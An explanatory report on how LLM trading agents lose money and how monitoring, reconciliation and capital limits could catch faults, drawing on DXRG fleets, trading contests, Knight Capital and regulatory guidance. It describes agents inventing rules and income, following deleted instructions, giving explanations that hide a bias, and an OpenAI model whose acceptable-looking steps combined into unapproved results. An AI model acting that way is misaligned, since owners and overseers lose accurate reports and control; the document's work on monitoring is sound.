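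The liquidations in this group came from 70 different agents, so a few broken ones can't explain them. Agents with a lower frequency setting held 411 momentum positions, and none were liquidated. The frequency setting may not have caused the difference, because users who choose the maximum may also ask for higher leverage or riskier coins. DXRG did not randomly assign settings, so it can't say how many liquidations a lower setting would have prevented.

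The figures for paper accounts are probably too favourable. Every simulated order filled at the current market price with no slippage, the worse price a trader often gets when an order reaches the market. The accounts paid no funding, a regular charge between holders of long and short positions that can raise or lower a trader's costs. The simulation also liquidated positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have, so there would have been more liquidations with real money.

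### Human traders and stronger models

DXRG recalculated all fees at one common rate and found that the DXAP fleet had lost $217,000 in total by 26 July. Without fees, the fleet would have lost $148,000, so fees made up about a third of the loss. On 12 July, DXRG found that no user was ahead.

Barton and colleagues compared the fleet with human traders on Hyperliquid, the exchange whose prices the paper accounts used. Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for the humans, although both held positions for about two hours. Over the week, 15% of active agents were in profit, while 53% of the human accounts were.

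The 9-point difference in win rates may be due to chance, because the agents completed only 353 trades in those four days. If the trades were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way. But trades made on the same day tend to win or lose together, and Barton and colleagues warn that ignoring this makes their error margins about 2.5 times too narrow. Correcting for this widens the margin to about 13 points, which is larger than the difference. The agents also bet on rising prices in 78% of their trades, compared with 60% for the humans, so a few days of falling prices would hurt them more. The human sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may not represent ordinary traders.

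Using a better model did not clearly improve trading choices in a test DXRG ran in June. DXRG gave Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen3.7 models 416 situations recorded from its live system, and calculated how far each model's choices fell short of the best result achievable with hindsight. The average shortfalls were between 2.633% and 2.644%, and the differences were well within what chance could produce. The full test cost $203.61 with Claude Fable 5 and $8.25 with qwen3.7-plus.

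The models differed in how consistently they chose trades. When DXRG presented each situation three times and required a trade, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases and the Qwen models changed theirs in 90–95%. Claude Fable 5 still picked no better trades than the others, and all the models chose about as well as someone picking at random.

This is fairly good evidence that switching among these three models would not have fixed the fleet's short-term picks. It is much weaker evidence about long runs, because each situation was a single decision based on a fixed record. No model had a chance to notice, three weeks into a run, that its memory contained an outdated instruction. A stronger model could be much better at catching that kind of error even if it were no better at predicting the next price move.

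### Contests with real and pretend money

Alpha Arena, a contest run by the start-up Nof1, gives different models real money to trade under identical instructions. In its first season, in October and November 2025, six models each received $10,000 to trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies for 17 days. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes a loop that called each model every two to three minutes with prices and account data but no news.

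One of Claude Sonnet 4.5's trades shows how much risk the agents could take. The model bought Bitcoin with 20 times leverage, so a fall of less than 4% would have liquidated the position. Including two other holdings, its total exposure reached about $91,000 on an account of roughly $12,300. Claude kept to its exit plan through 443 consecutive evaluations over almost 16 hours, and the position closed automatically with a profit of about $1,840 before fees.

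Claude nevertheless ended the season with $5,799, according to the crypto news site ForkLog. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max won with $12,231, DeepSeek finished with $10,489, and the remaining three models had between $4,126 and $5,445 left. Together, the six lost about 30% of their $60,000. Reports differ on the individual losses. GPT-5 lost 59% according to ForkLog's figures, but Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* puts its loss above 62%.

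Qwen made 43 trades in the season and Gemini 2.5 Pro made 238, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). Frequent trading incurs more fees, but Qwen also used high leverage, so it may have won more because of a few large bets than because it traded less. Nof1 acknowledges that the samples were small and that early successes might be luck.

The next round, called season 1.5, ran for two weeks in November and December 2025. Eight models traded American technology stocks through crypto tokens that track their prices. Each model entered four contests with different instructions and received $10,000 per contest, so the total stake was $320,000. They lost about a third of it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026), and only six of the 32 accounts made a profit. ForkLog reported Grok 4.20 as the winner. It gained 12% on average and made money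 in all four contests, so the other seven models had two profitable accounts out of 28.

Nof1 has announced a second season in which models can search the web and reason for longer. The season had not started by late November 2026, according to Sina, so Alpha Arena has no results yet for models released this year.

When several models compete in a trading contest, one will often make money by luck, so the median model's result is a better guide than the winner's. ThinkAdvisor reports that the blog Flat Circle followed 11 such contests, and that at least one model made money in each, but the median model did so in only two. The blog post *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* describes the results of publicised trading bots as indistinguishable from random.

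*AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is more useful for judging how much of a loss came from the market, because it compares agents with an index. Six models traded simulated accounts at live prices and had to look up news and other information themselves. The tests ran from 1 October to 7 November 2025 for American and Chinese shares, and from 1 to 14 November for cryptocurrencies.

| Market | Index | Average of the six agents | Best agent | Worst agent | Agents that beat the index |
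|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American shares | 1.87% | 3.83% | 9.56% | −0.06% | 3 |
| Chinese shares | 1.65% | −1.33% | 1.31% | −3.86% | 0 |
| Cryptocurrencies | −14.30% | −15.70% | −12.18% | −18.63% | 1 |

The crypto agents lost 15.7% on average, but holding the index would have lost 14.3%, so almost all of their loss came from the falling market. In China the agents lost money even though the index rose, so a falling market can't have caused their losses there.

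Fan and colleagues credit DeepSeek's better result in crypto partly to its large cash reserve, which reached about 41% of the account. An investor who kept 15% in cash and the rest in the index would have done just as well without trading again. The agents' good average result in American shares is also weak evidence of skill, since it comes from five weeks of trading and depends heavily on two models.

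### Compounding errors or ordinary losing trades

A growing state error costs an agent more and more as a run goes on, whereas an agent that only lacks skill should lose roughly the same amount per trade in its first week as in its last.

Most of the losses in the DXAP data seem to come from ordinary bad trades. Its agents tended to buy assets that had just gone up. In the four hours before an agent opened a position, the price had moved 1.37% in the position's favour on average. In the four hours afterwards, the price moved 0.07% against the position, which is indistinguishable from zero. The software encouraged this habit by showing each agent the three assets that had gained the most. The agents picked the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list. Adding 770,000 tokens of context to the prompt made no measurable difference to the agents' choices.

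In 43.2% of positions, the price moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within a day, which is close to what random picks would have achieved. If σ is the typical hourly move, the chance that a randomly moving price gains 3% at some point within 24 hours is about 2 × [1 − Φ(3%/(σ√24))], where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the six volatility levels in DXRG's data, the average chance is about 42%. About half of the positions that reached the 3% gain closed at a loss, and Barton and colleagues conclude that agents often reach a profit and fail to keep it. But since random picks would reach that gain about as often, the result gives little reason to think the agents found good trades and then wasted them.

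Automatic exits would still have reduced the losses. DXRG calculated that closing every position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the result by an average of 0.39% of the position, mainly by avoiding liquidations. None of the 16 exit rules it tried made the fleet profitable.

Some errors also persisted. One DXAP agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and was still citing the old text three weeks later. Other agents recorded income from funding payments that the paper accounts never made. In one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 new positions had no protective exit order because the system had hit a quota and did not try again. An agent that assumed its exit order was in place would have been making a state error.

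Agents that wrote to their memory more often tended to earn less, with a correlation of −0.20. Bad notes may have led to bad trades, but agents may equally have written more after losing money.

Some evidence suggests that errors do not grow steadily. Fabrication in DX Terminal Pro's trades fell by more than half over three weeks, even though the prompt and model stayed the same. Agents may have recovered from invented rules, or the most error-prone ones may have stopped trading by then. DXAP's leverage was high because of settings that users had chosen, so the danger was present from the first trade.

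DXRG could test for compounding more directly by comparing the same agents' losses in the first and third weeks, after allowing for market moves and fees. Neither paper reports such a comparison. The documented cases show that false beliefs can last for weeks in a live trading system, but those beliefs aren't needed to explain the published losses. The DXAP fleet lost $217,000 over roughly 6,400 closed positions, an average of about $34 each.

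## Can monitoring stop a faulty agent in time?

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares that its customers had not ordered. The firm took 45 minutes to stop the trading and lost more than $460 million. The software contained no language model, but much like the agent that always reads its holding as zero, it kept trading without a correct count of what it had already bought. Knight's systems had started sending warnings an hour and a half before the market opened.

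### An order router without a working count

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order from the American securities regulator, traces the failure to Knight's router, the program that splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to the exchanges. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never retested Power Peg.

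In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace an older function, Power Peg, and reuse the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written rule requiring a second person to do so.

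On 1 August, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the setting switched on Power Peg, which kept trading after each customer's order was filled. 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

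Knight had plenty of evidence that something was wrong. From 8:01 a.m., one of its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the router and reported the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and employees generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior employees saw large positions building up in an account that held, among other things, trades the system could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to the router. Unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so they would have passed the limit almost at once. The monitoring screen displayed no limits, raised no automatic alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy.

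Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Orders arriving at those servers then set off Power Peg too. If Knight had disconnected the router first, the same mistake would have produced no new trades. The SEC found that the firm had no procedures to guide its staff in such an incident.

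Knight had a smaller accident ten months earlier, in October 2011. After a weekend disaster drill, one trading desk kept using the test data when real trading resumed on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed that desk's system but still had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data. Knight settled the 2012 case for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) announced the case as the first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the markets.

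### How slowly profit and loss reveal a fault

The most obvious thing for an owner to watch is the account's profit or loss, but this is a slow signal. Suppose a fault costs an agent 0.1% of its account a day on average, while ordinary price moves swing the account by 2% a day (one standard deviation). After n trading days, the expected loss adds up to 0.1% × n. The random swings partly cancel and add up to about 2% × √n. A common test for whether a loss is more than bad luck is whether it stands at least two standard errors from zero, which here requires:

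0.1% × n = 2 × 2% × √n

That gives √n = 40, so n = 1,600 trading days, or more than six years of stock trading. If the losses compound, the account will have lost about 80% of its value on average by then. The test would still miss the fault about half the time, because the actual loss is about as likely to be smaller than expected as larger. An 80% chance of detection would take about 3,200 days.

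In general, the wait is (2σ/μ)² days, where μ is the average daily loss and σ is the daily swing. A fault that costs 1% a day would show up in 16 days, so monitoring profit and loss can reveal large faults reasonably quickly. Checking more often does not reveal small faults any sooner. An agent that trades every ten minutes around the clock produces 144 readings a day, but the loss in each reading is so small relative to the noise that the test needs 230,400 readings, which still takes 1,600 days. Subtracting the market's own moves, as Wang did when measuring the agents' skill, shortens the wait. If this halves the daily swing to 1%, the wait falls to 400 days.

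An owner who repeats the test every day will also get false alarms, because random swings will eventually carry even a break-even agent past the two-standard-error line. Barton and colleagues had a similar problem in their research at DXRG. One of their p-values, which measure how easily chance alone could produce a result, moved from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277 as they kept checking it.

Agents that should have performed alike got very different results. Identical prompt templates produced results about $3,500 apart. When DXRG ran identical trading instructions on schedules 15 minutes apart, one version lost $88 and the other gained $21. A fault can even raise profits for a while, as happened in TradeTrap when a holding was falsely shown as zero.

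### Checking the agent's records against the broker's

State errors are much easier to detect than small losses, because the agent's record of its holdings differs from the broker's. Before each order, ordinary code fetches the position from the broker or the blockchain and compares it with the figure in the agent's prompt, a check accountants call reconciliation. For the $5,000 agent that always reads its holding as zero, the two figures differ by $50 on the second turn, so the code can block the second purchase. The check catches the fault within one cycle, even if the fault is profitable.

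The check must get the broker's figure by a separate route from the prompt. If the same faulty code supplies both, both figures will be zero and the check will pass. The check can also calculate the holding independently by adding purchases to the last confirmed figure and subtracting sales.

Several other faults in DXRG's fleet would show up in a similar comparison:

| What the agent goes by | What to compare it with | Fault this would expose |
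|---|---|---|
| Income in its notes | The account's payment history | Funding payments that it never received |
| An exit order it assumes is in place | Open orders at the exchange | A protective order that failed |
| The strategy it cites | The user's current strategy | Trading on deleted instructions |

Monitoring has to check the resulting position or order, not just whether the request went through. In one of DXRG's tests, 14.9% of tool calls failed even though the connection reported success, because the error message came back inside a normal reply. For the same reason, Barton and colleagues recalculate an agent's profits from completed trades instead of relying on the agent's own report.

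Reconciliation also produces false alarms. The exchange may have filled only part of an order when the check runs, and fees or a stock split can change a balance without any new trade. The code can wait until no orders are pending, allow for rounding, and raise an alarm only if a mismatch lasts two turns. In the $5,000 example, waiting the extra turn would allow one more unwanted purchase of $50.

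Knight had part of such a system. Trades that matched no customer's order went into the account with the $2 million limit, and they accumulated there as the fault developed. Comparing the orders entering and leaving the router, one of the controls the SEC found missing, could have exposed the excess orders in time for code to block the next one.

Reconciliation can't detect a bad decision based on correct records. If an agent confuses two mergers and stakes a fifth of the account on the wrong one, its records and the broker's will still agree.

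### Recording the path from instruction to settlement

To find out why an agent made a bad trade, investigators need to see the information the model had. For every model call in DX Terminal Pro, DXRG stored the user's settings and instructions, the finished prompt, the model's answer and stated reasoning, the proposed action, the result of the automatic checks, the vault's holdings and the outcome on the blockchain. Barton and colleagues call this record an instruction-to-settlement trace.

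Such a trace can separate faults that look the same from outside but need different fixes. If an agent fails to make an expected trade, the model may have misread the prompt or relied on an outdated memory, the user may have given contradictory instructions, or the checks may have correctly rejected the order. Software can catch some contradictions before trading begins, such as when a user asks the agent to hold a coin permanently but sets the holding-style slider to short.

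The log also has to keep the prompt and settings that applied at the time. An investigator who looked up only the user's current strategy could not tell whether the agent was disobeying it or following an older one. Monitoring software can have bugs too. At one point, DXRG used a query that read only the last message in turns that contained five messages.

A model's stated reasons are a poor guide to why it made a choice. In a test of 18,560 model calls, DXRG rotated the names attached to the same market data and found that models chose coins named after animals more often than others. They did so even when their explanations cited market data, so a reviewer who read only the explanations would have missed the bias.

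A full trace can prevent a loss only if a program reads it while the agent is running and can block the next order. In DX Terminal Pro, DXRG waited until after the fact to calculate measures such as how often agents cited fees, and did not feed them back into live trading.

### Screening orders for the risk of liquidation

DXRG tested a check of this kind on past trades from DXAP. Barton and colleagues gave a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, the information the trading agent had seen and the order it had written. They used the small model's internal activity to estimate which positions would end in liquidation. Of the 6,390 positions, 205 were liquidated.

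When the check flagged the riskiest 10% of orders, it caught 71 of the 205 liquidations, and 11.1% of its flags were correct. A simpler score based on 25 measured features caught 57, and 8.9% of its flags were correct. Flagging the same number of orders at random would have caught about 20.

The better check still missed 134 liquidations and raised about eight false alarms for each one it caught. Barton and colleagues call the result provisional. The trades came mostly from paper accounts. The small model was also a stand-in for the one that made the trades, so the result doesn't show that the trading agent itself recognised the danger.

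The check gives no warning before the agent writes an order. Information the agent had seen up to that point did not improve on the simpler score, and the improvement appeared only after the small model had read the order. The check would therefore have to run after the order is written but before the agent submits it, which is feasible for software but leaves little time for a person.

A much cruder rule does better on nearly the same data. Flagging every position opened by a momentum agent on the highest trading-frequency setting would have covered about 11% of positions and caught 128 liquidations, with about 18% precision. The comparison favours this rule because DXRG identified that group by looking at where liquidations had happened, so the rule would probably do less well on new trades. Still, it makes sense to check whether an elaborate risk monitor would beat a simple filter on users'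 settings before building one.

### Who acts on an alert

The time a monitor has to stop a faulty agent is roughly the unwanted exposure the owner can accept, divided by the rate at which the agent adds it. The $5,000 agent buys $50 of coins every ten minutes. If its owner can accept $200 of unwanted coins, there are 40 minutes to detect the fault, react and stop the agent. An owner with a phone at hand could manage that, but one who slept for eight hours would wake up to another $2,400 of purchases. At Knight, unwanted positions grew by nearly $150 million a minute, so no person could have reacted quickly enough to keep them below $2 million.

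Having people approve every action in advance would avoid the need to react quickly, but a large fleet would require many reviewers. DX Terminal Pro's agents made 7.5 million decisions in 21 days, about four a second. If each review took 30 seconds, about 124 people would have to be reviewing at all times. Only about 300,000 of the decisions led to an action on the blockchain, and reviewing just those would take five people at a time.

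For an individual owner, this comes to about four actions a day, which is few enough to read. The claim that people can't review every action is therefore much stronger for a company running thousands of agents than for someone running one. The individual owner's difficulty is timing, because requests can arrive at night and prices change before the owner answers. In one wave of selling, DX Terminal Pro's agents placed 438 sell orders a median of 9.5 seconds apart.

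Approval also works less well if the owner stops reading the requests. An owner who has approved 200 sensible trades may barely look at the next one because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output without checking it properly. Frequent false alarms can also make people less attentive. A check that raises a false alarm on 1% of turns would produce about 60 over 6,000 turns, or more than one a day for six weeks. The owner could easily dismiss a single real fault among them. There is little direct evidence of how owners of trading agents respond to repeated alerts, so it's hard to say how large either effect would be.

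An automatic stop removes the delay, but it also acts on false alarms. If DXRG's check had blocked every order it flagged, it would have stopped eight harmless orders for each liquidation it prevented. Blocking them all would be worthwhile only if preventing a liquidation saved more than eight times what the average harmless order would have earned. A false alarm from reconciliation may do much less harm, because the code can fetch the balance again and let the agent continue if the figures match.

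Pausing an agent can also be risky if it has a leveraged position, because the price keeps moving. A safer stop would block orders that increase exposure while leaving protective exit orders in place. It would need the broker's record to tell which orders increase exposure, because the agent's own records can be wrong. The TradeTrap agent sold shares it didn't own, but its records showed each sale reducing its exposure.

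Developers of general-purpose agents have also found that checking each action separately is not enough. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that worked on its own for long periods. Its individual steps could look acceptable even when together they led to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

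OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents and reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions. It judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The first version was deliberately cautious, and the company has since tuned it to interrupt less. OpenAI gave no figures for missed cases or false alarms, so its account suggests that such a monitor can work but gives little indication of how often it does.

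The $5,000 agent's steps are also acceptable individually, although it isn't trying to get around any rule. Most checks on individual orders would allow a $50 purchase. But the agent was told to hold only $50 of the coin, so a simple check on the total would flag sixty such purchases in ten hours.

### What supervisors ask of firms

The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published in draft on 10 June, lists 12 practices for financial firms that use AI. The ninth covers testing and ongoing monitoring of performance, and the tenth calls for effective human oversight suited to factors such as a system's risk and autonomy. The board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, offers the practices as options rather than an international standard, and expects less from smaller firms and in less important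 uses.

The final version followed on 15 October and made stronger recommendations on agents. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the board now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The board dropped its earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that agents' actions can change over time, especially if they gain new tools or receive new prompts. A firm that tests an agent only before launch could easily miss such a change.

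Approval triggers are more practical than having a person approve every action, which Breeden thought was unlikely to be realistic. How much they help depends on what sets them off. Requiring approval for orders above $500 would never stop the $5,000 agent, because it buys only $50 at a time, but requiring approval whenever the agent's and broker's records disagree would stop it on the second turn.

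American bank regulators have left agents out of their main guidance on models. The Federal Reserve issued its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, jointly with two other regulators on 17 April, replacing guidance from 2011. It describes ongoing monitoring as evaluating whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change, and recommends procedures for dealing with problems. But a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to decide on controls for such systems through their own risk management.

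SR 26-2 mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Its recommendations are not enforceable, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. A large bank can consult it on how to monitor a conventional statistical model that forecasts prices, but it does not cover a language-model agent that trades on those forecasts. According to KPMG, the regulators planned to request information on AI models, including agentic ones.

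Neither document is written for private individuals who connect a model to their own brokerage account. These investors have to set up a comparison with the broker's records themselves or find a service that does it. Otherwise, they depend on their broker's protections, including any order limits and kill functions that the law requires.

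## How far do capital limits bound the loss?

A capital limit restricts how much money an agent can use or lose. It can work even if nobody notices the fault, because the code rejects further orders once the limit is reached. How much loss it prevents depends on what it restricts and whether it is enforced in code or only stated in the prompt.

### Six limits on one faulty agent

In this example, the $5,000 agent always reads its holding as zero, so it buys another $50 of a coin every ten minutes. The coin loses 0.1% of its value each turn. Each row below adds a single limit, enforced by code that gets the true holdings from the exchange.

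| Limit | Effect on the faulty agent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A separate account with $1,000 | Money runs out after 20 purchases | Loss of the whole $1,000 |
| $100 per order | None, since each order is for $50 | Any number of small orders |
| $200 in any one coin | Code blocks the fifth purchase | Repeated buying and selling, with a fee each time |
| No borrowing | Purchases stop at $5,000 | Loss of the whole account |
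| One order an hour | Spending $5,000 takes about 100 hours instead of 17 | One very large order |
| Stop after a $250 loss | Trading ends at turn 102, when the agent has already spent all its cash | A sudden fall that skips past the $250 mark |

The separate account is the most dependable of these because it doesn't rely on any measurement. But it caps the owner's loss at the deposit only if the agent can't borrow or sell short. An automatic top-up also extends the possible loss to whatever is in the owner's bank account.

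A cap on exposure needs a careful definition. If the code values holdings at current prices, a fall in a coin's price makes room for more purchases. After a 25% fall, the four purchases in the example are worth $150, and the agent can buy a fifth. It could lose more than $200 this way without breaking the $200 limit. Short positions should add to the total instead of cancelling out purchases. An agent that owns $5,000 of one coin and owes $5,000 of another has a net exposure of zero, but it loses on both if the first falls and the second rises.

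Exposure can also grow between orders. Wang gave three models a margin account that let them hold positions worth up to twice their own money. None chose to borrow, and their exposure averaged 47%, but in one run total exposure still reached 125% because prices moved between decisions. A check that runs only when the agent places an order can't prevent that.

The same leverage limit can be safe in one market and dangerous in another. At 5 times leverage, a 20% fall wipes out the owner's money. In the calmest sixth of the positions in the DXAP fleet, hourly moves of 0.31% correspond to a typical daily move of about 1.5%, so a 20% fall is about 13 times a typical day's move. In the most volatile sixth, a typical daily move is about 8.6%, so a 20% fall is 2.3 times that. Barton and colleagues therefore recommend that the order system scale leverage to recent volatility, rather than relying on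 the model to do so.

An hourly order limit mainly gives the owner more time to step in. An owner who sleeps for eight hours would wake up to $400 of unwanted coins instead of $2,400. The limit should exempt orders that reduce exposure. Otherwise, an agent that has just used its hourly order can't sell during a crash.

### Losing an account in small steps

A cap of 5% of the balance per trade still allows an account to lose almost everything over many trades. If 100 trades in a row each stake the full 5% and lose all of it, the account keeps 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, of its starting balance. An account of $5,000 would be down to about $30. Shares rarely lose their entire value in one trade, but a losing bet on a prediction market normally loses its whole stake because the contract pays nothing.

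A more plausible case than a hundred straight losses is an agent with no skill that keeps buying 50-cent contracts on events with an even chance. If a cap limits each stake to 5% of its balance, and it wins 50 bets and loses 50, it keeps (1.05 × 0.95)^50, or 88% of its money. Without the cap, if it overestimated its chances at 60% and followed the Kelly criterion, it would stake 20% each time. With the same wins and losses, it would keep (1.2 × 0.8)^50, or 13%.

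A cap also protects well against a single huge error. According to Finder, a website that compares financial products, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde was meant to send a small crypto tip to a stranger on X on 22 February 2026. It sent its entire holdings instead, worth about a quarter of a million dollars by the bot's own account. An OpenAI employee had built the bot days earlier, given it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes". Finder argues that the safeguards brokers offer would not have stopped the transfer, partly because it happened before anyone could react. But a cap enforced by code works without anyone reacting. Limiting each transfer to 5% of the balance would have reduced the loss from this error to about $12,500.

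Fees can drain an account even if the agent makes no bad trades. At DX Terminal Pro's fee of 2.3% per swap, an agent that swaps its full balance 100 times at constant prices keeps 0.977^100, or about 10%, of it. If each swap moves only 5% of the account, the fee is 0.115% of the balance and the agent keeps 89% after 100 swaps. A cap on total turnover would limit these losses more directly. An agent that may trade its full balance only ten times a month would lose at most about 21% of it to fees that month.

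### When the price jumps past the stop

A limit on cumulative loss closes the agent's positions once the account has fallen by a set amount. Suppose an agent has $1,000 of its owner's money and holds $5,000 of a coin bought at $100, with a stop set at a 20% loss on the account. The stop triggers when the coin falls to $96. If the coin trades at every price on the way down, the code sells at $96 and the owner loses $200.

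If the price instead jumps from $97 straight to $88, nobody is buying at $96, so the code sells at $88 and the owner loses $600. A jump to $75 would cost $1,250, more than the account contains, and either the owner or the exchange would have to cover the difference. Shares can jump like this any morning because news arrives while the market is closed.

The loss from a jump is the exposure multiplied by the size of the jump, so capping exposure protects better than tightening the stop. If the agent held $1,000 of the coin instead of $5,000, the fall to $88 would cost $120.

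A stop also limits the loss only while the agent stays stopped. An owner who restarts the agent after each 20% loss has 0.8^3, or 51%, of the money left after three stops. A daily loss limit of 5% that resets every morning allows a loss of 64% in 20 trading days.

Barton and colleagues calculated what automatic exits would have done for DXAP. The positions that had ended in liquidation would have improved by an average of 7.17 percentage points each, providing about 60% of the total gain. Without those positions, the average gain per position falls from 0.39% to 0.17%.

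Like other results from paper accounts, that estimate is probably too favourable. DXAP's system also sometimes failed to place the protective exits. Barton and colleagues propose placing the purchase and its exit as one order, so that either both go through or neither does.

### Limits written in the prompt

Agents can follow a written limit well. In a follow-up study on rta-bench-1, Wang changed one rule at a time in the prompt GPT-5.6 Luna used to trade nine large stocks and index funds. Wang ran each changed prompt six times, twice in each of the three market periods, and paired each run with a run of the original prompt that had the same period and random seed. A rule to keep at least 30% of the account in cash when the market looked uncertain or risky lowered the average share in stocks by 30.3 percentage points. The share fell in all six pairs, and the largest drawdown shrank by an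 average of 9.4 points.

The agent kept more cash than the rule required. In an account that can't borrow, a 30% cash minimum can never require cutting the share in stocks by more than 30 points, and this rule didn't apply in every market. When Wang told the agent to hold 30% in cash at all times, it cut its share in stocks by 36.7 points. An error on the cautious side is harmless, but it means a prompt rule is not a precise control.

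Holding more cash also did not make the agent better at trading. The permanent 30% cash minimum raised its return by 11.9 points in the falling market of 2022 but lowered it by 21.4 points in 2020, when prices rebounded. In an earlier pilot with three models, returns averaged 7.3 points higher with a set of four risk rules (95% interval −0.7 to 14.5). In the follow-up, returns were 7.5 points lower with the same rules (−23.1 to 6.2). Both intervals include zero, so neither study shows that the rules affect returns.

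DXRG required DXAP agents to calculate and state how far the price could move before liquidation, but this did not lead them to make smaller trades. Agents stated this distance in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position. Of the positions opened in those turns, 5.8% ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of positions opened without stating it.

The two results are compatible because Wang's rule set how much cash the agent had to hold, while DXRG's rule only required it to do a calculation. An agent can correctly calculate that a 20% fall would wipe out its position and still open it because its user chose a high risk setting. When DXAP users named a specific leverage, the rank correlation between the requested and actual leverage was 0.84.

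The gap between 5.8% and 1.2% is a correlation, so it doesn't show that stating the distance makes liquidation more likely. For example, suppose 10% of 100 aggressive positions and 1% of 100 cautious ones end in liquidation, whether or not the agent states the distance. If agents state it for 80 of the aggressive positions and 20 of the cautious ones, the liquidation rate is 8.2% with a statement and 2.8% without. Barton and colleagues give a similar explanation, that stating the distance is a sign of aggressive intent. Randomly choosing which agents must state the distance would test this. Wang's paired runs are better causal evidence because only the rule differed, though they cover just one model and six pairs.

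Prompt rules can also backfire. In testing before DX Terminal Pro, the phrase "allocate up to 33%" was meant as an upper limit, but some agents read it as a target and traded on every turn to get back to it. Barton and colleagues fixed a similar problem with trading frequency by replacing exact numbers in other parts of the prompt with comparisons, but that fix can't be used for a limit that has to be a number.

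Users can also mistake a prompt rule for a hard limit. DXAP's trading-frequency slider setting reaches the agent only as text, and users' written strategies routinely overrode it, so agents traded far more often than the slider indicated. In DX Terminal Pro, the slider usually took precedence. Among agents on the lowest activity setting, those whose users insisted on trading still traded on only 3.95% of turns, compared with 1.51% for the others. Both systems used the same five sliders, so an owner can't tell from the screen whether the slider or the written strategy will take precedence.

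Even an obedient agent will break a written limit on its holdings if its prompt always shows a balance of zero.

### The hard limits in DX Terminal Pro

DX Terminal Pro combined prompt rules with limits in code. The trade-size slider only guided the model. Agents spent about 2% of their available ether at a time on the lowest setting and about 95% on the highest. Each vault also had a maximum trade size and a maximum slippage that the model could not exceed. Other checks rejected trades in unapproved tokens and trades larger than the vault's balance.

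The agent's software traded with an operator key, a credential that could submit swaps but could not withdraw money, change the user's settings or strategies, transfer ownership of the vault or call other programs on the blockchain. This ruled out the kind of mistake that emptied Lobstar Wilde's wallet, because the key could not send money to a stranger. A thief with the key could still have traded badly on purpose, for instance by making the vault buy a token that the thief was selling. The approved list limited this to the event's 12 tokens.

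The other limits could be tight or loose, depending on their settings. The maximum trade size could be set from 5% to 100%, and a vault set to 100% effectively had no cap. The slippage limit could be set from 0.10% to 50%. At 50%, a vault could pay $1,000 for tokens worth $500 and still pass the check.

None of these limits restricted the cumulative loss, and the median vault lost about half its stake. With roughly 300,000 actions across 3,505 vaults, the average vault made about 86. If each action had been a swap of 5% of the account at constant prices, fees would have cost about 9% of the balance. At 95% per swap, they would have cost about 85%. Vaults differed widely in how often and how much they traded, so these figures are only illustrations, but they show that an agent can lose most of its money through orders that each pass every check.

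### What the law requires of firms

In the United States, Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, requires a broker with access to an exchange to have controls that limit its financial exposure (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010). The rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires the broker to reject orders that would exceed a credit or capital threshold set in advance for each customer and for the broker itself. The broker must also block orders with an unreasonable price or size and orders that look like duplicates. It must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial checks and review all its market access controls at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

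The capital thresholds protect the broker and the market more than the customer. If an agent spends its owner's last $5,000 on a falling stock, the broker already has the cash and loses nothing. A check for duplicate orders might catch an agent that buys the same $50 of shares every ten minutes, but many customers want repeated orders. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* suggests instructions such as buying $100 of a stock every time its price falls by 2% or more in a day. The broker can't easily tell such a plan from a fault, because it doesn't know what the owner told the agent.

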